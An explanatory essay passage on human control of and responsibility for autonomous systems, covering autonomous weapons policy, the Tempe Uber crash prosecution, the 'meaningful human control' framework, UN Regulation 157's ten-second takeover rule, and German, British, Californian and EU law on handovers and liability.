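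Supporters of leaving the decision to kill with a person argue that someone who takes a life must treat it as a life and judge whether taking it is justified, and that software which matches a sensor reading to a target type does neither. Their case doesn't depend on people being more accurate. The laws of war also require judgements about context, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Autonomous weapons could also let a few people launch many attacks without anyone having to look at the victims. The same reasoning applies to a human operator who approves targets every few seconds without examining them.

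The two sides are closest on weapons that intercept incoming missiles, where the target is an object and its path is strong evidence of what it is. They disagree most about weapons that search for people. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. US policy bans neither outright, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

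In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed this.

In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed that the laws of war require human control and judgement over lethal autonomous weapons. The group's report, which is not a treaty, allows people to exercise control indirectly, including through measures taken before the weapon is used. A commander who sets the area, hours and type of target before launching a drone could claim to have met this requirement. Critics could reply that the commander never judged whether the particular person the drone finds should die.

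## Who answers for a failed handover, and what does the law require?

After a failed handover, people tend to blame whoever held the controls last, even if that person had them for only a second. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the people inside. Operators take the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, and this protects the machine's reputation.

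Aviation rules can produce this result. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then loses control, only the pilot can be officially classed as having failed. Elish found that American news reports on the crash of Air France 447 concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had begun replacing the type of airspeed probe that froze, though not yet on this aircraft.

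Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The machine indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians could not have known. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and they could, in principle, have stepped in. Both were true in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety operator was looking down.

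### The Tempe prosecution

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the operator. The county's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She sent the case back and advised having an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with the victim's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

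In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either argument.

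The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had more control than a typical operator in a moral crumple zone, and blaming her was reasonable, since federal investigators thought that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Criminally charging only her is harder to justify, because the same investigators also faulted Uber. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons, since proving a company guilty of a crime usually requires more than showing that it managed risk badly. But Polk did not state any, so nobody outside her office can judge them.

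The example would be much clearer if the operator had watched the road and still reacted too late, since the car's alert left no time to take over.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what people need before they can fairly answer for a machine. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the dispute over autonomous weapons and gave it two necessary conditions:

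- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking depends on how the system would behave in different circumstances. Image software once learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on familiar pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that slows at roadworks only because it recognises traffic cones does not track the reason for slowing, which is to protect the workers. It would not slow down if someone had knocked the cones over.

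Tracing extends an old idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are responsible because of an earlier, sober decision to drink and drive. With a robot, the earlier decision may belong to an engineer, a manager or a regulator. Being present is not enough for control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the machine without understanding what they are approving.

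### Three seconds' notice

Suppose a car drives itself while its driver reads, and gives three seconds' warning before the automation switches off at roadworks. If takeover times follow the log-normal curve used earlier, with a mean of 2.72 s, about a third of drivers will not have touched the controls by then. Others will have grabbed the wheel without understanding the scene.

The driver wants to protect the workers, but this wish cannot affect the car's movement in time, so the handover fails the tracking condition. It could pass if the car kept braking by itself, because the reasons a system tracks need not be those of the person on board, and the designers and lawmakers also want the workers to be safe.

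The tracing condition is harder to meet. The driver probably does not know that the warning lasts only three seconds, or what the car will do afterwards. The engineers know, but may assume that the driver will be responsible for any crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in an army whose programmers understand a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while its commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the system and feels responsible for its use, as the condition requires, which leaves a responsibility gap.

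A company could close the gap in responsibility by making one manager answerable for the length of the warning and giving that manager the data on how long drivers need to take over. Drivers can still bear some responsibility if they choose to make the handover impossible, for example by climbing into the back seat, but reading a book because the manufacturer allowed it is not such a choice.

Users also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. An airline can have its aircraft inspected and its pilots trained in a simulator, but a car buyer has no safe way to try out a three-second handover at motorway speed.

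### Objections to the two conditions

The conditions do not settle whose reasons count. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking tracked a defensible human reason, to prevent needless hard braking, but it worked against the pedestrian. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must first decide which reasons are relevant, so two people who disagree about that can apply the same conditions and reach opposite results. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the framework and tries to resolve it to make the conditions easier for designers to apply.

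The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy. A company could appoint a well-trained safety manager who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it but has no power to change it. That would meet the condition's wording while making the manager another moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably object, since they want people along the chain who can prevent harm and are motivated to do so. Their formal definition requires understanding, but it would be stronger if it also required power.

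A person can meet both conditions for control and still act wrongly, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they offer the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, for a system to be acceptable. The more practical problem for an engineer is that the conditions contain no numbers, so lawmakers have had to choose some.

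### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the clearest time limit for a handover. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

1. If the car knows of the event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. If the event is unexpected, such as a fallen load, it must issue the demand on detection.
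2. The car keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down, but normally must not stop.
3. It must make the warning more urgent after 4 s at the latest.
4. If the driver does not respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than 10 s after the demand began, and brings itself to a stop.
5. It must not move off again after that stop until a person makes it.

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, and it must brake or swerve at any time if a collision is imminent.

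A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 m in the first 10 s. During the manoeuvre it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes another 9 s and 163 m, so the car needs more than half a kilometre in all. Most people need less than 10 s to respond. In the log-normal example, only about one driver in 700 would not have touched the controls by then, but in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment some drivers took more than 25 s when nothing was urgent.

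The regulation also does not let the car give up control when the time runs out. The car must keep driving or bring itself to a stop, so the three-second handover would be unlawful in normal use. During a takeover demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can still override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

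The regulation still has two weaknesses. The car may treat a driver as available based on signs from the last 30 s, such as blinking and head movements, so someone who fell asleep 20 s ago might still count as available. The car may also drive away by itself after an emergency stop, because the ban on moving off again covers minimum risk manoeuvres but not emergency stops. Cruise's robotaxi, which the regulation did not cover, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after that kind of stop. However, a separate clause requires the car to respond to any collision that a careful human driver would have recognised.

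The regulation covers how manufacturers build cars and leaves liability to each country. But it requires the car to store data on how the system and the driver interacted, which should help a court establish who was in control.

### The new UN rules

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. They require audited safety management, continuous monitoring after sale and driving at least as good as a competent human's, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must meet these requirements. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver.

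Countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for countries to accept each other's approvals.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM says in roughly a month, but a working group official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after its adoption in June 2020.

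### National and European rules

The laws below all give someone a duty during a transfer, but few put a number on the time.

| Law | Who must act | Time allowed | Who is liable if that person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driver on board | Driver | Immediately, after a warning with enough time in reserve | Owner, even without fault; driver, unless they can show they were not at fault |
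| Germany, driverless | Technical supervisor | As soon as the vehicle signals and the supervisor can assess the situation | Owner, even without fault; supervisor, if negligent |
| Great Britain, person in charge | Person in charge | A transition period long enough to prepare | That person, for driving offences after the period; insurer, for damage |
| California, driverless | Company | 30 s to answer emergency services; 2 min to redirect cars | Company, for traffic violations; general liability law, for damage |
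| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee the system | No figure | Company, through fines; other laws, for damage |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervisor of a mobile machine | No figure | Other laws |

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. If such a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who is usually at a distance. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data let them assess it properly and it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it. The vehicle must also enter a minimal risk condition if the radio link breaks.

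If the supervisor is slow to respond, the vehicle therefore waits instead of choosing a movement itself, though it may block the road while stopped. The procedure is also safer than the yes-or-no question that Waymo's car sent its assistant about the school bus in Austin, because the supervisor has to assess a particular movement. Anyone who is hurt can claim from the owner without proving that anybody made a mistake, and the limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million per accident. The owner's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

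The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the strongest protection to the person on board. While the approved system is driving, the "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control, commits no offence through the way the car is driven. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false information, and the penalties are heavier when the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. This places criminal responsibility higher in the company than the Tempe prosecution did.

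The protection ends with the transition period, even if the person has not taken over. The Act tries to make this fair by requiring the car to give a warning that the person can perceive, allow enough time to prepare, and deal safely with a failure to respond. But a user-in-charge who has fallen ill could still be accused over where the car stopped, and would have to rely on a driver's ordinary defences. Under a separate act of 2018, the insurer compensates victims of a car that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

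California regulates the company more than the individual assistant. The state has required a communication link between driverless test cars and a remote operator since 2018. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Companies must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds, which would have helped the San Francisco dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold during the 2025 blackout. That limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves, which were the main cause of the congestion.

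The US federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and leaves most questions of driving and liability to the states. The federal standards do not set a reply time for remote assistants. A standing order from the road safety regulator requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days, which helps investigators afterwards but does not help a car waiting at a junction for a remote assistant. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require manufacturers to present evidence that their systems are safe. A regulator could then ask whether a fleet has enough remote staff for its busiest hour, even if the law did not specify how many it needs.

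Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person with three seconds' notice could hardly do any of this, but the article sets no minimum notice period. Its practical effect will depend on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively".

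The EU has also postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as those in recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Those products include many medical devices, so the later date matters for surgical robots. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle approval rules.

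The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots that move around a site autonomously. Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, it must alert its supervisor to present or impending dangers that require intervention, and it must not operate while the function is inactive. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area where it moves, directly or through a camera. This role is closer to remote assistance than to teleoperation. Restricting the supervisor to these actions also reduces the harm a mistaken or badly informed command can do.

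National law, rather than either EU law, decides who compensates an injured person. A new Product Liability Directive also applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if nobody was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. Manufacturers know from experiments that many drivers need more than three seconds to take over. A court could therefore find that a three-second warning is a defect and order the manufacturer to pay, even though the driver was the last person at the controls.
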